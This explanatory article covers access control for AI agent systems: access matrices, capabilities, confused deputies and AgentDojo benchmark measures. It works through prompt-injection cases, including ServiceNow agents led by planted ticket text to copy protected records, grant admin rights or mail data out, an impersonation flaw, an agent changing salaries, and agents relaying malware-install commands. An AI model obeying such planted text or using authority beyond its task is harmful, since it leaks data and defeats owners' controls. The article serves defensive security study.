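# Access control in systems of AI services

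## Systems of AI services and the basic terms of access control

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may take actions such as reading a file, changing a database entry, spending from an account or sending a message in someone's name. The subject took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one computer and some wanted to keep their files private. It has become pressing again because a growing share of software consists of AI components that call one another, call ordinary programs and ask people for information or approval. Each of these calls relies on someone's authority, and someone has to decide how much of that authority the call may use.

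### Services, and systems made of them

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defined services as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. He argued against the idea that advanced AI would have to arrive as one general agent with its own goals. He expected complex services to employ narrower ones, so the same component would be a server to whatever calls it and a client of whatever it calls.

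Drexler observed that limits on the information that one component receives carry through the rest of the system, because "a component cannot transfer information that it does not have", however the components encode their messages. He also suggested watching which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production has good reason to call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should set off a warning. Both ideas are appealing largely because they don't require anyone to understand what goes on inside a neural network. But the first applies only to information that a component has no way of getting. A component that lacks a permission can often ask another component that has it, and much of the difficulty of access control between services comes from such requests.

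*AI Services as a Research Paradigm* (Kovarik, 2020) describes the work of a small group that set out to study one technical problem from Drexler's report but found that it first had to settle the basic concepts. Kovarik also included hybrid systems, in which people perform some of the services and AI performs the rest, arguing that even very advanced AI services will probably stay entangled with human work. The paper is a research agenda and answers few of the questions it lists. The hybrid view is still convenient for access control, because the manager who approves a payment and the program that makes it can be listed in one table under one set of rules.

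The systems that companies now run generally combine agents with tool servers. An agent is a service in which a language model chooses the next action. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and calls other services to do the parts, and the agents it calls are its sub-agents. Tool servers are ordinary programs that offer operations a model can call, such as searching a mailbox, often through a common interface named the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the participants into five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the system, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tool endpoints where operations take effect. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

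One general-purpose model can fill several of these roles at once, so an orchestrator and a reviewer may differ only in their instructions and in what each can access.

### An example system and its access matrix

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) works through the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and delivers it to one recipient. A similar small system is enough to show the basic terms.

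A sales analyst wants a quarterly summary sent to Alice, the contact at a partner firm. An orchestrator reads the sales records in a record store and writes a draft. A reviewing service, a second language model, comments on the draft. A human approver reads the result and enters a decision in a register. The orchestrator then places the message in a mail service's outbox, and the mail service sends it only if the register holds an approval for that text and that recipient. The record store also contains the payroll, which is irrelevant to the task.

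Every participant is a principal, meaning a human, organisation or service in whose name a request can be made or judged. Principals act on resources, and a permission allows one kind of operation on one resource. An access matrix lists principals as rows and resources as columns. The model goes back to Butler Lampson's work, including *Protection* (Lampson, 1971).

| Principal | Sales records | Payroll | Draft | Approval register | Outbox |
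|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | read | – | read, write | read | add |
| Orchestrator | read | – | read, write | read | add |
| Reviewing service | – | – | read, comment | – | – |
| Human approver | read | – | read | read, write | – |
| Record store | read, write | read, write | – | – | – |
| Mail service | – | – | – | read | read, transmit |

A column of the matrix is an access control list, kept with the resource. The list for the outbox has three entries: the analyst may add messages, the orchestrator may add messages, and the mail service may read and transmit them. A row is a list of capabilities. The reviewing service holds only one, which identifies the draft and grants the right to read it and comment on it.

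The two readings contain the same facts but suit different jobs. An auditor checking who can see the payroll reads down a column, while an engineer working out what a hijacked orchestrator could do starts by reading along a row. The engineer has to search every resource if the system stores only access control lists, and the auditor has to search every principal if it stores only capabilities.

Access control lists and capabilities also work differently. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the standard early account of the field, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) imagine a wall around each object, with a guard at a door in the wall. With an access control list, the guard establishes who is asking and checks for them on a list of names. With capabilities, the guard inspects an unforgeable ticket and need not ask for a name. Tickets are attractive for delegation because a holder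 can pass one on without waiting for an authorized person to edit a list. The tokens that agents now present to tool servers are a kind of ticket.

The matrix has two well-known gaps. One is that a principal's authority, meaning everything it can bring about, is larger than the permissions in its row. The orchestrator may read the sales records and add to the outbox. Together, those permissions let it queue an email containing the whole sales database to a stranger, and only the mail service's check on approvals prevents the email from being sent. Similarly, the reviewing service has no access to the sales records, but it sees any record that the orchestrator pastes into the draft. Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing control "putting strings on information" and reported that systems offering it were rare and incomplete. One of them, ADEPT, labelled each new file with the highest classification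 among its inputs. Such rules are now called information-flow control.

The other gap concerns changes to permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering this requires checking O'Hara's entry for X, then whether O'Hara may alter that entry, then whether O'Hara may alter the rule about who may alter it, and so on. This regress arises routinely in a system where services hand authority to other services in the middle of a task.

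### Checking a request

When a message arrives in the outbox, the mail service has to establish who made the request (authentication) and determine whether the rules allow it (authorization). A valid signature can prove that the message came from the orchestrator, but it does not show whether this text may go to this address.

An enforcement point is where software checks these questions and can refuse the request. In the example, one enforcement point controls access to the record store and another is in the mail service. An instruction in the orchestrator's prompt not to access the payroll is not an enforcement point, because it cannot block the request if the model makes it anyway.

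Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles, four of which matter most here. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and calls for suspicion of any shortcut that stores the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. Least privilege asks that every program and user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Fail-safe defaults mean that access depends on an explicit permission, so an empty cell is a refusal. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because somebody who is wrongly blocked tends to complain, whereas a mistake in a scheme of prohibitions tends to let somebody in unnoticed. Separation of privilege requires approval from two separate parties, as when the mail service needs both the orchestrator's message and the approver's entry.

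The other four principles are to keep the mechanism small, keep its design public, share as little of it as possible between users, and make it easy enough that people use it correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a second look but may still be sound.

Few organisations fill in an access matrix cell by cell. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, so that anyone with the approver role may write in the register. Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request based on properties of the requester, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. For instance, it might allow a message only if the recipient works for a listed partner and the approval is less than a day old.

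Attribute rules matter for agents because plain cells are coarse. The analyst agreed to send one summary to Alice, but a cell containing "add" permits sending any text to any address. Zhou and Zhang describe nearly the same case. A policy correctly specifies the content and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that only permits sending mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly, yet enforces much looser limits than the user approved.

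### When a model chooses the requests

A reviewer can read an orchestrator written as fixed code and list the requests it might make, so the access matrix is a second line of defence. An orchestrator run by a language model composes its requests during the task, from the user's goal and any text it has read, so nobody can list them beforehand. The permissions then become the main description of what the system can do, and the orchestrator might use overly generous entries in the matrix that a well-behaved fixed program would never use.

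Least privilege gets harder to apply too, because the job no longer fixes the privileges. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for their report task. One processes the approved records locally, and the other pulls a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. Both might produce an equally good report. Someone who begins with the hosted plan and trims its permissions to the minimum will find every remaining permission indispensable, and will still have granted far more than the task required. They therefore apply the principle to the choice of plan. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that reach goal g with at least quality q, let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and let G be the permissions in the current grant, the part of the user's authority handed over for this task. The planner looks for

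π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

and asks for a wider grant only if it finds no such plan.

This is the right way to state the aim, but it leaves two problems unsolved. First, an agent often has to look at some resources before it knows which plans exist, and looking requires permissions. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising a limited exploration first and the chosen plan afterwards. Second, one cannot always rank two plans by how much they expose. Reading a sensitive file on the company's own machine and sending a harmless one to an outside firm are different kinds of exposure, and which is worse depends on the company.

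Another complication is that a check at the start of a task misses later changes. For example, a sub-agent can carry on after the orchestrator has changed its plan, and an approver can withdraw consent while a message waits in the outbox.

### Prompt injection

Language models receive both instructions and data as text, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that they lack a formal way to tell the two apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting text in material that the model will read, and the model follows the text as if it were an instruction. The attacker needs no password or access to the system, only the ability to add text to that material.

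Suppose a customer writes a request in an order's comments field for the assistant to mail the customer list and the payroll to Bob. The orchestrator reads the comment along with the other sales records, and the model complies. The record store refuses the request for the payroll because that cell is empty. The outbox accepts a message to Bob containing the customer list because the orchestrator may add messages. The mail service then holds the message because it has no approval. Without that check, the list would have gone out without violating any permission. A program that an outsider leads into using its own authority in this way is called a confused deputy, and the problem is much older than language models.

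Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization as well as a model defect. A tool endpoint is both a resource the system must protect and a source of unverified text. They conclude that a sound access decision needs a record of who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the request came from.

Agents can't ignore everything in tool results, because their job requires reading them. Zhou and Zhang instead limit which decisions each source may influence. A trusted directory may supply Alice's address, since this settles a choice already inside the grant. If a retrieved document contains a request to send Bob a copy, the request carries no authority because it would widen the grant.

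### How AgentDojo measures attacks and defences

Several later designs report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with mail, calendar and files; the messaging application Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has tools that read and change a stored state. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for example in an incoming email.

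The security cases pair every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The first version had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks in the workspace setting, 21 and 5 in Slack, 20 and 7 in travel, and 16 and 9 in banking. That makes 97 user tasks and 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 security cases.

Evaluations that use the benchmark rely on two measures. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Testers record it both with and without attacks, and under attack a case counts only if the agent completes the task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Both are computed by fixed functions that inspect the state afterwards, for example to check whether money was moved or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection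 that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Neither number is very informative alone. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and an incompetent agent has a rate close to zero. Among the 2024 models in the original tests, the more capable ones were generally easier to attack, probably because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

With a defence called the tool filter, the model picks the tools that the task requires before it reads any outside data, and loses access to the rest. This applies least privilege for the length of one task. With the filter, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5 per cent of cases. Without defences, an attack that addressed the user and the model by their correct names succeeded in 47.7 per cent. The filter works when the user's task only requires reading data and the attacker's requires writing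 it. It fails when the tools cannot be chosen in advance, or when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17 per cent of cases. The report to Alice has this second problem because the task includes sending mail. Some attacks need no extra tools. For example, text in a hotel listing can tell the model to recommend that hotel.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 pairs of tasks. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model in front of every tool call and reports both attack success and utility. It also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which some third-party instructions are helpful. This is useful because a defence that ignores every instruction in tool results could do well on security but still be useless for much real work.

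A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks that the testers tried. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to take new attacks because a defence that stops a fixed list of them may fail against one written to defeat it. The rate also records what agents did, not what they could have done. If the orchestrator in the example had full access to the payroll but no injection task targeted it, the score would be the same. Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to count the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as the ones that occur. The possible effects seem more important to count when a system's main protection is its permissions.

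## The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), about eleven years after the event, and called it "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details. A user typed an ordinary command, the compiler followed its code, and the operating system applied its rules correctly, without anyone stealing a password or tampering with a program.

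Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also made the compiler record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also contained the billing file, BILL.

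A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system's check passed because the compiler held the licence. The debugging output then replaced the billing information.

Hardy went through the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse the name BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler received the licence. Somebody would have had to examine every place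 where the compiler wrote to a file to notice this.

### Whose authority a request uses

The compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it. Its programmers intended it to use the licence for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but the compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using when it asked to open a file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file without presenting a credential, and the system grants or refuses the request.

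Tymshare could have saved the billing file by withdrawing the licence and using a finer access control list that named the compiler as a writer of STAT alone, as least privilege recommends. But a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. The compiler asks to write to STAT in a normal run because it has statistics to record, and in an attack because the user named the file. The system should allow the first request and refuse the second, but no entry in a list can separate them because the program, user, file and operation are the same. Hardy left the failure of access lists as an exercise for the reader, with the hint that STAT needs protection too.

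To fix the problem, Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL under the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some of the authority concerned things other than files. The rules for opening a file were already becoming too complicated, with fourteen boolean operators when Hardy last wrote them down.

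Capabilities remove the fault by having the user supply a capability to the output file instead of a file name. The compiler uses that capability to write the debugging output. Because the capability both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it, the compiler never has to check whether the user may write there. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability to it to supply. The compiler's own capability to STAT comes from whoever installs it.

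Hardy later built KeyKOS, an operating system based entirely on capabilities. He had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but they replaced so many special mechanisms that the systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. He was less impressed by attempts to add capabilities to a conventional system, which sometimes combined the disadvantages of both approaches.

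A deputy with capabilities can still make mistakes. Miller and colleagues point out that a program risks the same confusion if it tries every capability it holds until one works, so it has to remember what each one is for. This is harder to guarantee for an agent than for a compiler, because a compiler's code fixes which reference serves which purpose, while a language model chooses each time and planted text can influence its choice. Capabilities stop an outsider from naming a resource that neither party should touch, but an agent that holds references to both a customer list and an outbox can still be persuaded to send the list out.

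### Handing over less, and taking it back

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, works with a strict version of the idea called the object-capability model. Every component is an object. Objects interact only by sending messages along references they hold, and a message can carry further references. Suppose Bob and Carol are two such objects. Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in only four ways:

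- he had it when the system started;
- he created Carol;
- his creator held a reference to Carol and gave it to him at birth;
- a third object, Alice, held references to both of them and sent him hers.

Two groups of objects with no reference between them therefore stay separate, because no object can pass a reference from one group to the other. This differs from the common picture of a capability as a ticket that its holder can give to anyone.

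However, if Alice sends Bob her reference to Carol, he gets permanent, unconditional access to Carol. Alice can avoid this by placing a small program between Bob and Carol and giving Bob a reference to that program instead. The sketch below combines two such programs that Miller describes: a filter that lets only some operations through and a forwarder that Alice can switch off.

```
make_forwarder(target, allowed):
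    on = true

    forward(operation, arguments):
        if on and operation is in allowed:
            return target.operation(arguments)
        refuse

    switch_off():
        on = false

    return forward, switch_off
```

In the example of the assistant that prepares a sales summary, the orchestrator calls `make_forwarder` with the draft as the target and "read" and "comment" as the allowed operations. It sends `forward` to the reviewing service and keeps `switch_off` for itself. The reviewing service uses `forward` as though it were the draft, but an attempt to rewrite the text fails. When the review is over, the orchestrator calls `switch_off`, and the reviewing service's reference stops working. If the reviewing service has passed `forward` to another service, that service loses access at the same moment, so nobody needs to keep a list of who received it.

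The filter attenuates authority by limiting which operations are allowed. In *Expressing Security Constraints Using Capabilities*, Miller treats revocation as attenuation too, because it limits how long authority lasts. The revocable forwarder, which he calls a caretaker, goes back to David Redell's work of 1974, and Swasey (2017) gave it a specification checked with a proof assistant. A caretaker needs no administrator or change to the operating system, and any component that can create objects can make one in the middle of a task.

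A caretaker is safe only if the target doesn't give out direct references to itself or to other things worth protecting. If the draft's reply to "read" included a live reference to the sales records, the reviewing service would still have that reference after the switch was turned off. Miller's solution is the membrane. It wraps each reference that crosses it, in either direction, in a separate forwarder, and it switches off all the forwarders together. It leaves plain data unwrapped, because switching off access can't remove data that a recipient has already read.

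Networks cause another difficulty. If the caretaker runs on Alice's machine, she can be sure of switching it off, but all of Bob's traffic to Carol has to pass through it. Running the caretaker on Carol's machine avoids the detour, but a broken connection may then keep Alice's message to switch it off from arriving, so Bob keeps access that she has withdrawn. Miller suggests a dead man's switch, which turns the caretaker off when it loses contact with Alice for longer than a set period. Bob can then keep withdrawn access for no longer than that period.

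Forwarders also make audits harder. An auditor who checks which principals hold a permission on the draft will find the forwarder but miss the reviewing service behind it. Miller notes that this omission arises as soon as people follow good practice and hand out restricted access, even without malice or accident. The auditor has to trace what each forwarder passes on, and for whom.

### A market of services

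Miller had long been interested in cooperation between programs with different owners. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed organising software as a market in which objects sell services to one another and prices help coordinate what they do. They called the approach "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace. Drexler later described advanced AI as a collection of services. In *Markets and Computation*, a service that calls others passes on their charges, so the ultimate user pays all the costs that a request causes, directly or indirectly.

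Such a market needs security between the traders. The ULS Workshop Wiki's *AgoricComputation* quotes a definition of an agoric system that requires "encapsulation and communication of information, access, and resources among objects". An object therefore cannot take another's access rights, but can receive them if the other object sends them. Encapsulation prevents a client from taking a service's data or computing time without paying, while communication lets a service subcontract work that requires access to the client's files.

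### Boebert's objection

Many security researchers doubted that capabilities could stop secrets from leaking. Earl Boebert made the most influential argument in 1984, and it concerned two rules for classified information. The first is that a subject may read only what is classified at or below its clearance. The second, called the *-property, is that it may write only to things classified at or above its clearance, so that secrets cannot flow to lower levels.

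In Boebert's example, as Miller and colleagues present it, the subject Alice and a storage segment named Low are at the lower level, and the subject Bob and a segment named High are at the upper level. Alice may read and write Low, and may write High. Bob may read and write High, and may read Low. Each of these permissions obeys the rules. But Alice can store her capability to write Low inside Low. Bob can then read that capability and use it to copy the contents of High into Low, where Alice can read them.

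*Capability Myths Demolished* replies that the attack works only if anyone who can transfer data can transfer capabilities the same way. KeyKOS and most other capability systems have separate rights for reading data and reading capabilities, so a designer can let Bob read the data in Low without letting him fetch capabilities from it. Alice can still store her capability there, but Bob can't retrieve it. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof that systems with this separation can enforce the *-property.

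The reply drew criticism. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, which Frantz (2015) quoted and answered, Jerry Leichter praised the paper but complained that it met each objection by extending the capability model. Gutmann (2015) was harsher, comparing it to defending monorails or communism with carefully chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice. Leichter's complaint seems weak on this point, because the disputed systems already normally separated capabilities from data. Later practice has weakened at least part of Gutmann's criticism. In *Capabilities in production systems* (Karp, 2025), Kenton Varda, who designed capabilities into the Cloudflare Workers platform, names Android's Binder and Chrome's Mojo as capability systems, and adds that successful systems often use capabilities in impure forms and without calling them that.

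Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's attack succeeds where a capability is just a string of bits. Miller also accepts that nothing can prevent it between machines that distrust one another and communicate over an open network, because anything that carries bits there can carry permissions. His results don't cover covert channels, such as variations in response time that a program uses to signal a secret.

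This concession matters for AI services. *Comparing capability systems* (Karp, 2026) lists object references, opaque tokens and certificates as the types of capability system. Tokens and certificates, such as the signed tokens known as macaroons, are strings. A language model that can see a token can copy it into a document, an email or a message to another agent. The best protection is probably to restore the separation that KeyKOS had. Capability operating systems like KeyKOS keep a program's capabilities in protected memory and let the program refer to them by number. Similarly, the ordinary software around a model can hold the tokens and show the model only a label for each. The model can then request the use of a token but cannot give it away by writing text.

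### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no general method lets a designer determine in advance whether a right can ever reach someone who should not have it. The paper models protection as an access matrix and a fixed set of commands for changing it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a series of primitive operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

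In one example, a process named Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and becomes their owner. Sam gives another process, Joe, the right to execute Code and read Data.

| Process | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Under the original commands, only an owner can grant rights, so Joe can't pass anything on. Suppose someone adds a command that lets any process with "read" on a file enter "read" for another process. Joe can then give a third process, Ann, read access to Data, and Ann can give it to a fourth, all without Sam's approval. Adding this command doesn't change the table, so the table alone doesn't show whether Sam can safely give Joe access.

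*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) gives an example with the opposite result. A subject named Alice owns a file, and the commands let her transfer ownership. Another command grants "read", but only if the subject using it already has both "read" and ownership. Nobody has "read" at the start, so nobody can ever obtain it, even though ownership can move freely.

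Formally, a starting matrix is unsafe for a right *r* if there is a sequence of commands whose last command enters *r* into a cell that did not already contain it. Harrison and colleagues advise deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before testing whether it is safe. Otherwise the answer would be trivial, because an owner who can grant a right can always "leak" it.

They then show that the matrix can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one along. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each instruction becomes a command that tests for these rights and replaces them, creating a new subject when the machine moves past the end of its tape. The right for the machine's final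 state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so no algorithm can decide for every protection system whether a right can leak. Harrison and colleagues add that there is a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting matrix, whether a right can leak.

The question is easier to settle for restricted systems. Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one primitive operation, though they admitted that such systems are unrealistic, since creating a file and recording its owner takes two. Part of their analysis wrongly assumed that deletions could not matter, and Tripunitara and Li later corrected the proof. The question is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, but the computation probably takes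 exponential time. A much more useful result came in the same year as the work by Harrison and colleagues. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the time needed to settle the question grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter published by O'Reilly.

The theorem shows that a designer can easily choose rules that make safety undecidable. Miller complains that people often misread it as showing that safety is never decidable. A system in which agents start sub-agents during a task and give them rights already has operations for creating subjects and entering rights, so its designer should keep the conditions for using those operations few and simple.

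It also helps to settle for a cautious estimate. Let *EA* be the authority that components will eventually have, which is generally impractical to compute. Miller brackets it with two larger sets:

*EA* ⊆ *BA* ⊆ *TA*

*TA* is based on the references alone and assumes that every component will do the worst it can. In an object-capability system, it is easy to compute by following the references. *BA* is a tighter estimate that also accounts for what some components' code does. If a dangerous outcome is missing from either set, it cannot happen under the system's ordinary rules.

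In the sales-summary system, *TA* includes the orchestrator mailing the sales records to a stranger without approval. *BA* can exclude this because the code for the mail service's approval check is short enough to read. The orchestrator's language model has no comparable code to read, so a designer should assume it may make any request its references permit.

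## ServiceNow's agents that could recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks, personnel departments and other internal services. Its AI product, Now Assist, provides agents that work on the same records as the customer's staff. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a finding by its researcher Aaron Costello that a user who could only file help-desk tickets could get an administrator's agents to reveal a ticket the user had no right to read. This required no software fault, and Costello described it as "expected behavior" in a statement quoted by The Hacker News.

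### How the agents found one another

Now Assist agents can call one another even if nobody has placed them in a shared workflow. When one agent cannot finish a request alone, the platform looks for another that can help. AppOmni traced this to three conditions, all of which held by default:

- The language model behind the agents supports discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
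- The agents belong to the same team. Publishing agents to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant, puts them in one team automatically.
- Each agent is marked as discoverable, which also happens automatically on publication.

The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When a task needs an agent, the Orchestrator searches the team's discoverable agents for the most suitable one. AppOmni reports that most users, and even platform administrators, don't know these two components exist.

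The defaults effectively fill in an access matrix whose rows and columns are both agents. If every agent in a team can call every other, a team of ten has 10 × 9 = 90 call permissions, and nobody has decided on any of them individually.

### The planted ticket

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and summarised incident tickets. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records in any table derived from the platform's general task table. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

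This user filed a ticket with an instruction in its description field. The user wrote that the job required copying a protected ticket's contents into this one, and suggested finding another agent if the first could not do it. When the administrator later ran the summarising agent on the ticket, the agents copied the protected contents, although the system could have refused at several points.

| Step | What had to hold | Why it held |
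|---|---|---|
| The user files the ticket | The user may create tickets | The account has this right |
| The administrator starts the summarising agent | The administrator may use the channel and read the ticket | Both are within an administrator's rights |
| The agent reads the description | ServiceNow's prompt injection protection does not block the text | The protection was on throughout but did not prevent the attack |
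| The platform looks for an agent that can edit records | A suitable agent is discoverable and in the same team | The defaults made it so |
| An agent reads the protected ticket | The administrator may read it | The agents run with the administrator's rights |
| The Record Management agent changes the user's ticket | The administrator may change it | Same reason |
| The user opens the ticket | The user may read it | The user owns it |

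The access control list on the protected ticket worked correctly. It would have refused the user, but the request came with the rights of the administrator who had started the conversation. By default, Now Assist agents use that person's rights, not those of whoever wrote the text they are following. The summarising agent was thus a confused deputy, and the ticket number in the planted text played the same part as the billing file's name in Hardy's story. Restricting the channel to administrators did not help, because the attacker never had to talk to the agents. It arguably made things worse by guaranteeing that whoever triggered the attack would have wide authority.

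The damage depended on which tools the team's agents had. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to send the contents of records to an outside address.

Running the agents with the rights of whoever wrote the text would have blocked the copying, but it isn't a workable general rule. An agent handling a ticket may read a customer's description, a colleague's comment and a manual. If it kept only the rights that all the writers share, it could hardly update any ticket filed by a customer. Surapani and colleagues describe the same difficulty in an example about invoices. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without indicating that the user allowed only reading. The payment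 service then receives a valid credential and can identify the caller, but it can't detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

### ServiceNow's answer and the proposed fixes

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. That description is fair, because every component followed its settings, but the settings are harder to defend. The principle of fail-safe defaults would let one agent call another only after somebody had allowed it. Here, a customer who published two agents for unrelated jobs connected them without choosing to.

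AppOmni's main structural advice is to put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. In the demonstration, the Orchestrator would then have found no agent able to edit records, so the protected text could not have reached the attacker's ticket. AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still misuse the abilities of the remaining agents. Separate teams also don't help when a task needs both kinds of agent, for example when a summarising agent has to save its summary through a record-editing agent.

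Another fix is supervised execution, in which a person reviews an action before it happens. AppOmni recommends it for every tool that can change records or send email. The administrator would have seen a proposal to write one ticket's contents into another, and could have refused it. Customers also need to leave one system property at its default setting of off. When it is on, an agent with any autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously. Supervision works only if the reviewer notices that the proposed change has nothing to do with a summary. It also needs people with time to review. *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes a ServiceNow executive as saying that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check.

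Monitoring would probably have detected the attack, since a task that began as a summary ended with a change to a record. AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools that the agents used. It sells a monitoring product for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. If an alert comes after the change, the attacker can still open the ticket and read the text. According to Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context*, ServiceNow has since presented containment as a graduated response guided by risk, permissions and the business process an agent supports.

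### The impersonation flaw and the salary test

In January 2026 AppOmni disclosed a second ServiceNow problem, which Costello named BodySnatcher. It was an ordinary software vulnerability that required no prompt injection. ServiceNow had added a way for outside AI agents to send requests to its own agents. The new connections shipped with the same fixed secret for every customer and identified the person behind a request by email address alone, without a second login factor. An outsider who had the secret and knew an administrator's address could send requests as that administrator.

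Costello considered the impersonation alone a fairly small risk. The attacker could send messages but not see the replies, so the obvious use was to send a fraudulent request to support staff. The agents made the risk severe because an internal workflow could start any active agent, even one the customer had never deployed to a channel, if the impersonated user had the necessary permissions. The Record Management agent had the same identifier in every installation, and at that time it could create records in any table. Costello showed that an attacker could use it to create a new account with full administrator rights.

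The two attacks defeated different checks. In the ticket case, the platform correctly identified the administrator but acted on someone else's text. In January's case, authentication failed, and every later check passed because it relied on the wrong identity. Separate teams would not have helped in January's case, because the attacker could call the powerful agent directly. AppOmni says requiring a second login factor would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage.

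AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, ServiceNow replaced the credentials and removed the Record Management agent. Customers can still build an equally powerful agent, so Costello advises them to require approval for new agents and deactivate those unused for 90 days. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, classes the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the agent's part in the attack better than it fits the shared secret.

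In a third case, during an internal security test in 2025, ServiceNow's own staff persuaded an agent built for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports the test, based on an interview that Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine. The agent had access to a function that could change compensation records, which its job did not require, and nothing outside the model blocked its use. An agent that answers questions about leave needs to read leave balances, and with only that permission it could not have changed a salary, whatever anyone said to it.

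### Whether models obey other agents

An agent recruited by another could still refuse. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether it would in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They gave 18 models access to a computer terminal and tried three ways of getting them to install malware. In the first, the user asked for it directly. In the second, the researchers hid the instruction in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent that had the terminal.

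For each route, they tried six prompts, pairing each of three commands with each of two accompanying messages, and ran each prompt up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. By this measure, 17 of the 18 models were vulnerable to a user, 15 to a document and all 18 to another agent.

Those totals hide a lot of variation. The detailed results record how many of the six prompts worked on each model:

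| Model | From a user | From a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
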